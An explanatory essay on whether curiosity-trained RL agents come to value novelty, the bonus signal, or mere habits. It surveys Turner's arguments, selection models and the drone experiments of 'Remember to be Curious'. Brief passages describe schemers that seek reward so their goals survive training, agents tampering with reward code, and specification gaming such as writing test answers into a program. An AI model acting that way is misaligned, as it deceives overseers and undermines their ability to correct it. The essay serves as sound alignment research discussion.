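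The next premise is that when the robot puts trash away early in training, those computations are about trash, cans and the position of its arm. Its network has no concept of the button, so there is no button-seeking computation for the press to strengthen. In 2022, Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to happen to think that putting trash away leads to reward, and then have that thought reinforced. He argued that a robot working in a blue room could just as well think that putting trash away leads to blue walls.

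Turner concluded that motives about the world form first. Once the robot understands the button, it uses the motives it already has to judge whether to press it. Pressing it would reinforce more pressing and eventually leave the trash on the floor, so a robot that cares about cleaning up trash has a reason not to press it. Turner also expected intelligent agents to have some weaker interest in reward, as people do. He thought most people would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

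Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner argued that we can't infer from this that they will want high reward, because the same kind of inference fails for evolution. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly and through relatives, yet humans don't generally choose their actions to maximise it. Selection for reward also favours seeking anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things equally.

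In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, as in the junction example. Both Burda and colleagues and Pathak and colleagues trained their agents with methods of this kind. Turner still expected the main lessons to apply to other algorithms, though he thought the choice of algorithm would affect which values an agent develops.

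### What the argument rules out for a curiosity bonus

Turner's premises give strong reason to doubt that an agent would value the bonus signal. In random network distillation, the policy never receives the bonus as an input and has no representation of a training process that could compute it. The network therefore contains no computation about the bonus for the updates to strengthen.

The same premises don't rule out valuing novelty, because whether a room is new is a fact about the world and the agent's history in it. Turner's point about red objects supports the case for novelty, because if the code gives a bonus exactly when a room is new, training favours seeking new rooms as strongly as seeking the bonus. An agent that values novelty also isn't a reward optimizer by his definition, since it would choose a new room with no bonus over a familiar corner with one.

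Turner's premise about early computations creates a difficulty for novelty, however. Since doors are easier to detect than novelty, the network will probably respond to them first. When a door leads to a new room, the update can strengthen "go through the door", but it can't strengthen a comparison with the past that the network isn't making yet. Turner allows that rewards also create new computations, but he thinks updates most easily extend concepts the network already has. A person who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals. Likewise, a network that approaches doors might more easily learn to approach archways than to keep a record of visited rooms.

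This makes an agent more likely to learn exploratory habits or pursue correlates of novelty early in training, but we can't infer from it what the agent will have learned by the end. In a maze where half the doors lead back to familiar rooms, an agent that goes through every door earns less reward than one that chooses only the doors to new rooms, so training consistently favors telling them apart. Whether the agent learns to do so depends on its memory and on how long training lasts.

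Turner also discusses theorems which guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest possible reward, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. He points out that a learner who did this would inevitably become addicted to drugs, since it would eventually try them and find them rewarding. Real agents leave most things untried, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

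A curiosity bonus weakens this reply somewhat, because it is meant to make agents try things they otherwise wouldn't. Those include tricks that raise the bonus without any real discovery, such as standing in front of a noisy television. But an agent that does this need not value the bonus signal. The bonus may simply have reinforced standing in front of televisions, just as it reinforces going through doors. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the bonus for watching the television, make sure the agent could tell it was gone, and see whether the agent left before any retraining.

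### The argument from selection

The evolution example shows that selection for reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward, but not which motives are likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turns the selection argument into a method for comparing motives.

Their basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation in the network that influences its actions. It can be a narrow rule, such as the one for grabbing trash, or a motivation, which favours whatever actions the agent believes will lead to some result. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes makes training strengthen it. To predict how well a motivation will do, one draws a diagram of causes and effects, places the motivation's target on it, and asks whether pursuing that target would lead to the pattern being strengthened. Under a curiosity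 bonus, a simple version of the diagram is

$$\text{door} \rightarrow \text{new room} \rightarrow \text{prediction error} \rightarrow \text{bonus} \rightarrow \text{update}$$

Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that can each lead an agent to perform perfectly in training. Fitness-seekers aim at being strengthened by training, or at something that directly causes it, such as reward. Schemers aim at a consequence of being strengthened, such as long-run power, and seek reward in training so that their goal survives. A "kludge" is a mixture of narrower motives and rules that together earn the maximum reward.

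Scheming is far-fetched for a maze agent, since it requires knowing about training and making plans that extend beyond it. An agent that valued the bonus signal would be a fitness-seeker, and one that had only a collection of rules about doors, corridors and dead ends would be a kludge. An agent that valued novelty would fall between these two, because new rooms cause the bonus but are not the bonus. Valuing novelty fits training perfectly only if the bonus measures novelty perfectly. For example, an agent that valued novelty would soon walk away from a noisy television and miss bonuses that an agent that kept watching would collect.

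According to Mallen and Shlegeris, a patchwork of narrow rules does badly in situations the rules don't cover. If the agent also has a more general motive, and knows which actions would serve it there, training will strengthen that motive each time such a situation comes up. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns because those help on many texts, whereas memorising one text helps only on that text. A single general motive may also take fewer parameters than a long list of rules. But narrow rules are faster to compute, and they can cover every situation in training if training is not very varied.

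These considerations work like prior probabilities, which training then adjusts according to how successful each motive is. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't expect training to always produce the most successful motive, especially since it usually stops well short of perfect behaviour. They also say that their model would be of little use if early accidents determined most of what an agent later learns. Turner's argument gives some reason to expect this, since he describes each update as building on what the network already computes.

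Even "valuing reward" covers several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026), from an AI safety organisation, distinguishes agents that want the total reward of an episode from agents that want the return on their current action,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Seeking return, the discounted sum of rewards, is the same as seeking total reward when training gives a single reward at the end and doesn't discount it. The two can differ with a curiosity bonus, which arrives at every step. Suppose an agent must choose between a bonus of 0.5 now and a bonus of 1 ten steps later, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The later bonus adds only $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ to the return, so an agent seeking return takes the 0.5, while one seeking total reward waits. An agent that valued novelty could also prefer early discoveries to late ones, so taking the earlier bonus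 wouldn't by itself show that the agent cared about the bonus.

### One general motive against many local skills

An earlier essay, *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, makes the stronger claim that if training environments are varied enough, the only way to keep an agent on target in all of them is to give it the target itself as a goal. This assumes that training finds a policy that performs well everywhere. *Physics of RL* (March 2026) instead uses a small mathematical model to study when a general motive would spread faster than narrower skills.

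The model divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about reward and those in which it relies on local skills. The same mathematics works for other general motives, so here the general motive can be valuing novelty, and the local skills can be routines suited to a particular maze. The average reward in one maze is

$$R = p\,g + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent acts on the general motive in a given run, $g$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ is its average reward when it uses local routines. All three can change in training. Each lies between 0 and 1 and has an underlying score, like the action scores at the junction. If training adjusts the scores to increase $R$, they initially move at speeds proportional to

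$$p(1-p)(g-\ell), \qquad p\,g(1-g), \qquad (1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$$

for $p$, $g$ and $\ell$ respectively. The general motive spreads only while it earns more than the routines. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the agent uses it. The model also includes a learning speed for each skill, which it calls learnability, and a measure of how much learning in one environment transfers to another.

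Suppose the agent acts on expected novelty in just 1% of runs, earning 0.6 on average when it does and 0.2 when it follows its routines. All learning speeds are 1. At the start, the score for using the motive rises at a speed of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.4 \approx 0.004$, while the score for the routines rises at $0.99 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.16$, about 40 times as fast. If the motive's average reward $g$ stays close to 0.6, the agent will act on the motive in only about 1.02% of runs by the time the routines also earn 0.6 and the motive has no advantage left. In a single maze, the motive barely spreads because the agent rarely uses it during the period when it earns more than the routines.

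If the agent trains in 100 such mazes at once, what it learns in one maze about using the motive transfers fully to the others, but its routines don't transfer at all. The motive's score then rises 100 times as fast, at 0.4, while the routines still improve at 0.16. The motive controls half of all runs when the routines earn only about 0.3, and soon controls nearly all of them, because the agent no longer uses its routines enough to improve them.

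With these numbers, the motive needs about 60 mazes to reach half of all runs before the routines catch up. If it starts at 0.1% of runs instead of 1%, it needs about 550. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship from simulations. On a log-log plot, the number of environments needed, which it calls the critical diversity, forms a nearly straight line against the motive's initial probability. A general motive can also win without an early advantage if its skill improves much faster than the local ones.

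The result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet confirmed in real training. In the model, every run belongs to one of two types, and better routines don't help the general motive. The second assumption is probably wrong in a maze, because an agent that wants to reach a new room still has to get down the corridor. A commenter on the post pointed out that the model also leaves out the resources needed to use the general motive, such as memory and computation for keeping track of where the agent has been. If these were included, local routines could prevail over the general motive in more varied training too.

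The same commenter noted that arithmetic probably transfers well between tasks too, although it isn't a way of seeking reward. Variety in training helps anything useful in many environments, so according to the model it favours valuing novelty and valuing the bonus signal alike, provided the network can learn them. But the model does predict that training a separate agent on each game or maze, as the founding experiments usually did, would favour local routines. An agent trained on hundreds of different mazes should be more likely to value novelty, if the other conditions hold.

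### When two motives earn the same bonus

Variety can't decide between motives that earn the same reward throughout training. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (July 2026), an AI safety research group studied what happens then. In its model, each motive has a probability $\pi_i$, and training raises its score at a rate equal to that probability times the motive's advantage over the average. For two motives with the same reward $r$, and an average reward of $\bar r$, the ratio between them changes according to

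$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r)$$

As long as some worse alternative keeps the average below $r$, whichever of the two is more likely at the start becomes even more likely relative to the other. Suppose an agent pursues doors 10% of the time and novelty 5% of the time. Both earn 1, and everything else it does earns 0. The average reward is 0.15, so both have an advantage of 0.85. With a learning rate of 1, the score for pursuing doors rises by 0.085 and the score for pursuing novelty by only 0.0425, because the agent pursues doors twice as often.

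In Geodesic's simulations, agents with different starting motives performed identically throughout training and then behaved differently in new conditions. When two equally good options started out equally likely, chance in the first few samples could decide which one won. If an untrained network detects doors more easily than novelty, seeking doors would have an early advantage over seeking novelty, and good performance in training couldn't reveal it.

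The door habit's lead is less secure if it earns even slightly less than seeking novelty. Geodesic also simulated a case in which one strategy earns a reward of 0.8 and another earns 1. When the weaker strategy started out much more likely, the agent learned it first, but switched to the stronger one with enough further training. An agent that collects 80% of the available bonus by going through doors might still learn to seek novelty later. But training may end before the switch, or the lifelong bonus may shrink until there is little left to gain from it.

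### Policies, stored predictions and planners

Turner restricted his argument to policy gradients because other algorithms use reward differently. In Q-learning, the network learns a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which predicts the discounted reward that will follow. After each step, the algorithm moves this number towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. At the junction from the earlier example, suppose the agent predicts 0.28 for both left and right. It goes right, earns a bonus of 0.5, and enters a room where its best prediction is 0.20. The target is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.20 = 0.68$, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the prediction for right rises to 0.48. Next time, the agent goes right because 0.48 is more than 0.28.

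A Q-learning agent therefore chooses actions by predicted reward. But the prediction is a stored number, and it stays at 0.48 after the developers switch off the bonus unless the agent's input changes or the agent learns more. Such an agent would fail Dickinson's test. A network with memory, however, could learn to predict a low bonus for rooms already visited in the episode, and its choices would then depend on novelty.

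Before it acts, a planner uses a model of the environment to predict possible futures, calculates the reward in each, and chooses the best. Suppose it predicts bonuses of 0.1 and then 0.1 if it goes left, and 0 and then 0.5 if it goes right. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.19 and going right is worth 0.45, so it goes right. If it then learns that the room on the right is familiar and lowers its estimate of the 0.5 bonus to 0.05, going right is worth only 0.045, so it goes left without any retraining.

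| Method | How the trained agent chooses | Effect of switching off the bonus after training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | By learned action probabilities | None, unless the policy takes the bonus as an input |
| Q-learning | By the highest stored prediction of reward | None, unless the network takes the bonus as an input or keeps learning |
| Planning with a bonus model | By the bonus it calculates for imagined futures | The planner loses what it used to rank futures, if its bonus model goes too |

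A planner that calculates the bonus directly has the bonus as its goal by construction. Whether it also values novelty depends on the bonus formula. If static earns a high bonus, the planner will choose a television showing static over a new room that scores lower, but a bonus for information gain wouldn't keep it there for long.

Turner and gwern disagreed about how far this applies to AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves and judging the resulting positions with a neural network. Turner argued that a system would be optimizing reward if it relied mainly on direct search over the reward, but that AlphaZero doesn't, and its learned judgements might track something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replied that enough search corrects errors in these judgements, so the program plays for the true reward, winning,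 and will give up pieces or territory if that improves its chances. With curiosity, too, much depends on how far the search goes. A planner that looks two steps ahead and then relies on a learned value estimate may go to doors because the estimate is high near doors, even if it calculates the first two bonuses correctly.

### A policy that learns to follow reward

Gwern also objected to Turner's argument as it applies to policy gradient methods, the case it was meant for. These methods can train a network that learns from reward while it runs, even with its weights frozen. Researchers call this meta-learning.

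His example is a choice between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever because it gives the reward. If the experimenter freezes the network's weights and swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling left. The experimenter then trains a network with memory on the same task, swapping the rewards from time to time and feeding the network the rewards it has received. After a swap, this network might pull the wrong lever five times, get nothing, and then switch, even with frozen weights. The training algorithm is the same in both cases, but only the second network follows the reward to the other lever.

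This shows that an agent trained with policy gradients can pursue reward, but not that such agents usually do. The second network needed memory, access to its rewards, and training in which the rewarded lever changed. Gwern notes that a very short program could replace it on this task, by staying with a lever while it gives reward and switching after enough failures. Such a program follows reward without anything like a general desire for it.

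The two networks have close counterparts among curiosity-trained agents. A policy trained with random network distillation normally doesn't receive its bonus as an input, so it can't follow the signal as the second network does. The *Never Give Up* agent has memory and receives its previous bonus as an input. If a high bonus in one part of a maze tends to mean that more is nearby, the agent could learn to stay where the bonus has been high and leave when the bonus falls. It would then value the bonus signal in a limited way, even though it has no information about the code that computes it.

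### Turner's later view

In 2025 Turner withdrew one of his reasons for doubting that agents would come to value reward. He had assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, when its main motives form. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may act out the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI and partly because he thinks developers could easily make a language model prioritise reward if they tried.

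The concession makes little difference for a maze agent that starts with random weights and has not been trained on text. Turner's original premise still holds for that agent, except in cases like *Never Give Up*, where the agent receives the reward as an input. A pretrained language model with a curiosity bonus could more plausibly come to value the bonus signal.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer, and he has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system choosing reward without the task over the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering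 with the code that computes it. To disprove a second prediction, a result would also have to show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible, for instance by finding the behaviour in a model that had never read about AI.

These conditions exclude what Turner calls specification gaming, in which an AI finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program. Watching a noisy television for the bonus would normally count as specification gaming too. Even explicit reasoning about reward doesn't establish an AI's motive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes about OpenAI's o3 model that "we can't tell what it is". *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests language models by changing their beliefs.

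### Reward as evidence

Turner treats reward as something that shapes an agent, while the selection argument treats it as something an agent might come to want. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) proposes a third role for it in humans and animals. On his view, a reward signal is evidence of how good something is, and the mind aims at that goodness, a hidden quantity he calls basic value. He compares reward to sight. We use signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but our judgment is about the distance, not the signals.

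This would explain why a person might refuse to press a button that produces reward signals when nothing valuable has happened. The person knows the button's signals are misleading and can discount them, as one can discount a known optical illusion. Formally, the agent has beliefs about an unknown parameter $\theta$ that determines basic value, and updates them after each signal. De Font-Reaulx notes that even an ordinary learning algorithm, which treats the signal as reward, can arrive at the right values under suitable conditions if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if the signal responds to sugar when what matters is whether food is healthy.

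On this view, a curiosity bonus could be evidence about novelty or about how much there is to learn. If a room's bonus varies between 0.3 and 0.7 but averages the correct 0.5, the errors cancel out over many visits. The coin toss always yields a surprise of 0.69, so its error is the same every time and never averages out. An agent that understood how the bonus works could recognise this error and discount the signal, but it would need a representation of novelty separate from the bonus and a way to judge when the two disagree, and the standard policy-gradient update includes neither.

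## When an agent is able to represent novelty

An agent can value novelty only if its network has some record of where it has been, because two visits to the same room can produce identical images and still earn different bonuses. Valuing coins requires no such record, because a coin earns the same reward the first time as the thousandth.

With a lifelong bonus, whether a place counts as new depends on a table of counts or the weights of a predictor. These belong to the training code and disappear along with the bonus. The policy can't rebuild them, because its own memory normally starts empty in each episode. At most, its weights might encode which places had stopped earning a bonus by the end of training, which wouldn't help in a new maze. With an episodic bonus, whether a place counts as new depends only on what has happened since the episode began, so a policy with enough memory could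 work it out.

### Three identical corridors

Suppose three identical dead-end corridors meet at a junction. In each episode, the agent makes three choices and earns one point for every corridor it enters for the first time. After each visit, the environment returns the agent to the centre of the junction, facing the same way.

A policy without memory gets the same image all three times, so it has to use the same probabilities all three times. If it picks corridor $i$ with probability $p_i$, it misses that corridor on every choice with probability $(1-p_i)^3$, and its expected score is

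$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[1-(1-p_i)^3\right]$$

Raising a corridor's probability helps less the higher it already is, so the best memoryless policy gives each corridor a third. It then expects

$$3\left(1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3\right) \approx 2.11$$

points, and it visits all three corridors in only two episodes out of nine. An agent that tracks where it has been gets 3 points every time.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves a general version of this for agents that try to spread their visits as evenly as possible within one episode. When the best action in a state depends on how the agent reached it, the best memoryless policy has to randomise, and it explores less evenly than a policy with memory can. In the paper's main example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to see both. Without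 memory, the best it can do is choose either room with equal probability each time it is in the middle, so it sees the same room twice in half of its episodes.

Pooling visits from many episodes hides this failure. Entropy measures how evenly visits are spread. It is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an episode with one visit to each room and 0 for an episode with two visits to the same room. The coin-tossing agent averages 0.35 per episode, but its pooled visits divide about equally between the rooms, so their entropy is about 0.69. A map of visits pooled from hundreds of test runs can look perfectly even for an agent that has no memory of where it has been.

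A perfect score in the three-corridor task doesn't prove that an agent represents novelty either. The fixed rule "take the next corridor clockwise" also earns 3 points, and an agent can follow it by remembering only its last choice. If the policy received the time step as input, it could assign one corridor to each step and wouldn't need to remember even that. If the environment let the agent walk out of each corridor by itself, always turning left would be enough. In a simplified version of the two rooms, Mutti and colleagues found that the perfect agent only has to remember which side it just came from and go to the other.

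The rule and the record lead to different choices when something disturbs the routine. If the corridors are numbered clockwise and an agent enters corridor 1 and then, by accident, corridor 3, it goes back to 1 if it follows the rule but on to 2 if it has a record. Training favours the record more when such accidents happen more often. If a random draw replaces the agent's second choice in a quarter of episodes, an agent following the rule averages 2.83 points and one with a record averages 2.92. If that happens in every episode, the averages are 2.33 and 2.67.

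Varied environments have a similar effect. Corridors that join out of sight, or rooms with different numbers of exits, make more of the simple routines fail and so increase the reward for keeping a proper record. Without such variety, a network gains little by learning to keep one, and learning to do so can be difficult. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length, and with ten places and twenty steps there can be as many as $10^{20}$.

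### A bonus that changes while the policy learns

The bonus also changes during training, which makes it hard to learn from. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020) describes this problem in methods that store predictions of reward, such as Q-learning. Suppose an agent receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ on its $N$th visit to a room and no other reward, and its stored prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new bonus. After four visits the prediction is 0.55, but the fifth bonus will be only 0.45. According to Morere and Ramos, outdated predictions like this make agents explore too much and can leave them moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Someone watching might conclude that the agent was attached to those states when its predictions were merely out of date.

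With a lifelong bonus, an agent can learn whole behaviours and later drop them. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm with two cubes, and a simulated humanoid robot, with prediction error as the only reward. In the run they describe for the arm, it first pushed both cubes around. After about 15,000 episodes it preferred the red cube, and by 25,000 it could pick up a cube reliably. From about 40,000 it carried cubes out of the workspace, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 it started moving both at once. The humanoid learned to keep its balance, then to walk, then to sit down, and after about 55,000 episodes it went back to walking.

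The policy was a plain feed-forward network whose input was the current state of the robot and, for the arm, the cubes, so it could not tell whether it had lifted a cube before. As the predictor improved on lifted cubes, the bonus for lifting them fell, and the updates moved the policy on to something else. The agent therefore looked as if it got bored, although the search for novelty came from the whole training loop and the policy only produced whatever movement was being rewarded at the time.

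Groth and colleagues saved a frozen copy of the policy every 100 episodes during training, and these copies support this reading. Copies from the period when the arm was lifting the red cube also lifted it when tested. They then used sets of five frozen copies as skills for a new policy that had to learn to lift the red cube. Copies saved between 10,000 and 30,000 episodes helped about as much as a series of hand-designed rewards. So training produced useful routines, and the routine a developer got depended on when training stopped.

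Another response to a changing bonus is to show the policy what the bonus depends on. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare the problem to a reward that differs between odd and even steps. If the agent can't see which kind of step it is on, the reward seems to change for no reason, and the agent can't learn the best behaviour. With a count bonus, the missing information is the visit counts, so they give these to the policy as an extra input and leave the bonus formula unchanged.

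Agents with this input generally covered more of the test mazes. In a maze where reaching the only task reward took 75 well-coordinated actions, three kinds of agent came close to the best possible score only when they received the tally. One of the three had a recurrent memory, so in principle it could have counted its own visits. Its improvement with the tally suggests that a network can have enough memory to record its visits without learning to record them well.

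A policy that reads the tally can respond to novelty even if it has no memory and the bonus is lifelong. But it needs the tally after training too, so developers would have to keep that part of the training code running. Reading the tally also makes the agent's behaviour ambiguous in a new way. If the bonus is 1 for a first visit and 0 afterwards, the tally for a place is zero exactly when going there earns the bonus, so an agent that seeks out zeros could be pursuing either novelty or the bonus signal.

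### An explorer that keeps its own record

Older work on simulated buildings had already shown that memory helps. *Scene Memory Transformer for Embodied Agents in Long-Horizon Tasks* (2019) reports that agents rewarded for covering a space kept improving as their memory grew from 50 steps to 500, the full length of a trajectory. In *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020), memory was used to compute the curiosity bonus. In one set of scanned buildings, agents learned nothing meaningful when the bonus was computed from features of single images, but explored much better when the features came from a network with memory.

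*Remember to be Curious* (Goli, Kerr and colleagues, May 2026) gives memory to both the agent and the curiosity bonus. Its setup comes closer than the founding experiments to the conditions under which an agent could learn to value novelty. The agent is a simulated drone that explores scanned buildings. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees left or right, or pause.

During training, the bonus comes from a 3D reconstruction of the building, which the training code builds up as the drone moves. The reconstruction consists of a great many small coloured blobs, from which a renderer can produce the view from any position. After each action, the code renders the view it expects from the drone's new position and compares it with the real image. It blurs and shrinks both images first, so that fine texture doesn't count as novelty. If $e_t$ is the remaining difference and $\tau$ a fixed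 threshold, then

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } e_t > \tau \\ \text{a tiny penalty} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The code then adds the new image to the reconstruction, so the same view pays nothing a moment later.

The bonus is episodic, because the reconstruction contains only what the drone has seen since the episode began. The bonus for a view therefore depends on the drone's path in the current episode, and the same path through the same building should earn about the same bonus throughout training.

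The policy has a separate memory, a transformer (the type of network used in language models) that takes in the sequence of colour images and actions so far. It attends directly to recent frames and keeps a compressed summary of older ones. It never receives the bonus, the reconstruction, or the depth images and camera positions that the reconstruction requires. After training, Goli and colleagues discard the reconstruction, and the drone navigates from camera images alone.

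Training took 110 million steps in 800 buildings from the HM3D dataset. At 1,024 steps per episode, that is about 107,000 episodes, or 134 per building if spread evenly. A lifelong bonus would have given very little reward by the end.

Backtracking is the hardest part to learn from such a bonus. To leave a dead-end corridor ten metres long, the drone has to make 12 turns and 40 forward moves, and almost none of these 52 steps give it a new view. With a discount factor of, say, 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 at the end is worth only 0.30 at the start. If the policy has already settled into moving around nearby, the drone may never try backtracking. Goli and colleagues therefore made the drone take random actions 20% of the time early in training, and later reduced this to zero.

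### How much it explores

Goli and colleagues tested their agent in buildings that the drone had never entered: 100 from the HM3D dataset, each from two starting points, and 86 from the Gibson dataset. They compared it with two earlier methods, Active Neural SLAM and Occupancy Anticipation, which build a map as they go and choose destinations on it. Each earlier method had one version that used only a colour camera and another that also used depth. Completeness is the share of points on the building's reachable surfaces that lie within five centimetres of something the drone has seen.

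| Agent | HM3D, 256 steps | HM3D, 1,024 steps | Gibson, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Neural SLAM, colour | 45.28% | 65.39% | 73.14% |
| Active Neural SLAM, depth | 51.02% | 69.68% | 79.89% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour | 47.67% | 68.86% | 77.93% |
| Occupancy Anticipation, colour and depth | 52.71% | 74.62% | 81.23% |
| *Remember to be Curious*, colour | 56.5% | 74.94% | 82.42% |

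The curiosity-trained agent had the highest coverage on every measure. On HM3D, its lead over the best rival shrank from almost 4 percentage points at 256 steps to 0.3 at 1,024, though that rival had a depth sensor. Its final lead over the best other agent with only a colour camera was about 6 points.

The buildings were new, so the drone can't have been replaying memorised routes, which would be the crudest kind of habit. The result is weaker evidence of whether the drone tracks novelty. The rival agents keep an explicit map of where they have been, and they still covered less. Goli and colleagues found that some got stuck because their maps were wrong, while another spent too long inspecting every corner of a room. Completeness depends on how well an agent moves and divides its time, as well as on what it remembers.

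The drone's behaviour is more informative than its score. Goli and colleagues report that it seeks out doorways, goes down corridors and returns to junctions, and that it learned to cross areas it had already seen to reach unseen branches. No demonstration or hand-written rule taught it to do this. An agent that only heads for whatever looks unfamiliar in the current image would not cross several familiar rooms to reach something out of view. Backtracking is therefore better evidence than forward exploration that the drone keeps a record of where it has been, although a wall-follower also backs out of dead ends without keeping one.

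The same weights also worked in two AI-generated worlds, a hobbit village and a spaceship, with no further training. The drone followed corridors, found doors to new spaces, and collided with something only two or three times in 256 steps. What it learned doesn't depend on the look of ordinary houses. But both worlds have corridors and doors, so an agent that pursued those rather than novelty would have done well too.

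### Taking the memory away

To find out which memory mattered, Goli and colleagues trained more agents with parts of the memory removed. When they replaced the reconstruction with the forward-model bonus of Pathak and colleagues, the drone ended up spinning in place or stuck against a wall, even when its policy was a transformer with memory. This forward model learns slowly throughout training. If it predicts a room badly on the first visit in an episode, it will predict it about as badly on the second, so the agent can collect the same bonus again by going round in circles. The agent failed to explore even though it followed its bonus signal quite well, because the signal had stopped measuring novelty.

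Limiting the reconstruction to the last 64 frames had a milder effect, and the drone roamed only around its starting area. This too is a sensible response to the bonus. A view counts as new again 64 steps after the drone last saw it, so the drone can keep getting rewards by following a long enough loop through familiar rooms. An agent could learn to value novelty from such a bonus, but only in the sense of what it hasn't seen for the last minute or so.

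Goli and colleagues also kept the full reconstruction but limited the policy's memory. Policies that saw only the last 1, 4 or 16 frames explored less and made more local loops, as did a recurrent network of similar size. The drone can travel at most four metres in 16 frames. The results suggest that the full agent uses its longer memory to avoid places it has already been.

One comparison complicates this conclusion. When the policy received only the current frame but the critic kept its memory, the agent still explored better than one with no memory. Such a policy can't base its choices on which rooms the agent has already visited, so the critic's memory must have helped by improving the training signal. In the three-corridor task, for example, a random third choice is worth 2/3 of a point on average if the first two choices led into the same corridor, and 1/3 if they led into different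 ones. A critic with memory can distinguish these cases, so its advantages contain less noise and the policy learns more from each step. Some of the benefit of memory in the full agent may come from this effect.

Memory in the policy also has uses unrelated to novelty. With only one frame, a drone facing a wall can't tell whether its last attempt to move forward failed. With several, it can detect that the picture hasn't changed and turn away. The blind navigation agents of Wijmans and colleagues needed memory to reach their targets, although they received no reward for visiting new places. These ablations compare agents trained with different amounts of memory, so they show that memory helps an agent learn to explore. Establishing what the trained agent stores, and which of its choices depend on it, would take other methods, such as examining the network's internal state.

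### Turning the explorer to other tasks

Goli and colleagues then fine-tuned the explorer, continuing its training with a different reward. In one task, it had to find and approach apples scattered around a building, with a reward for each apple and a small penalty for each step without one. In the other, it received a photograph and had to get within 1.5 metres of where the photograph was taken, with at least half of the photographed surface in view. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on the task reward alone for 118 million steps, matching the explorer's 110 million steps of curiosity training plus 8 million of fine-tuning.

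The fine-tuned explorer did better than the agent trained from scratch on both tasks. Its advantage in apple-picking was greatest when the training buildings contained few apples, because the agent trained from scratch then tended to search a single room. In the photograph task, that agent only wandered. Even before fine-tuning, the explorer found some apples by accident.

This result gives developers a strong reason to use curiosity bonuses, but it fits several accounts of what the explorer had learned. Exploratory habits would bring the drone within sight of more apples, and fine-tuning would only need to add the habit of approaching them. An agent that valued novelty would find more apples too. Fine-tuning might also have turned the drone's exploration into a means of finding apples, whatever it was before. Success rates can't separate these possibilities, because looking in unseen rooms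 helps the drone find apples in all of them. Better evidence would be whether the fine-tuned drone passes up a visible apple to look into a new room, or how it behaves once it has collected the last apple.

### Tracking novelty without valuing it

The case that this explorer values novelty is stronger than for any of the earlier agents. Its bonus tracks novelty closely and stays at full strength in every episode. Its policy has enough memory to tell new from old, and it trained in 800 buildings, which offer far more variety than the single game or maze used in most early experiments. If the arguments about selection and variety are right, a policy trained this way should come to depend on novelty to some degree.

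How far the drone's exploration depends on novelty is an open question, because a simpler set of rules could produce much of what Goli and colleagues describe. A drone that goes through doorways, follows corridors to the end, turns round at dead ends, and takes the next branch when it gets back to a junction would cover a lot of ground in most houses. This is the clockwise rule on a larger scale. Training in 800 houses does little to discourage it, because houses are alike in that a door the drone hasn't used usually leads somewhere new.

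These rules would lead to different backtracking than a record of visited places would. An agent with a record should return to a junction when a branch there is still unexplored, but not when it has explored them all. An agent following the simpler rules should return in both cases. Goli and colleagues describe the backtracking based on watching the drone's trajectories, and don't report how often it returns to fully explored junctions. The drone's near-constant movement doesn't show whether it has a record or follows the rules either. After 1,024 steps, a quarter of the average HM3D building was still unseen, so an agent that valued novelty would have had no reason to stop.

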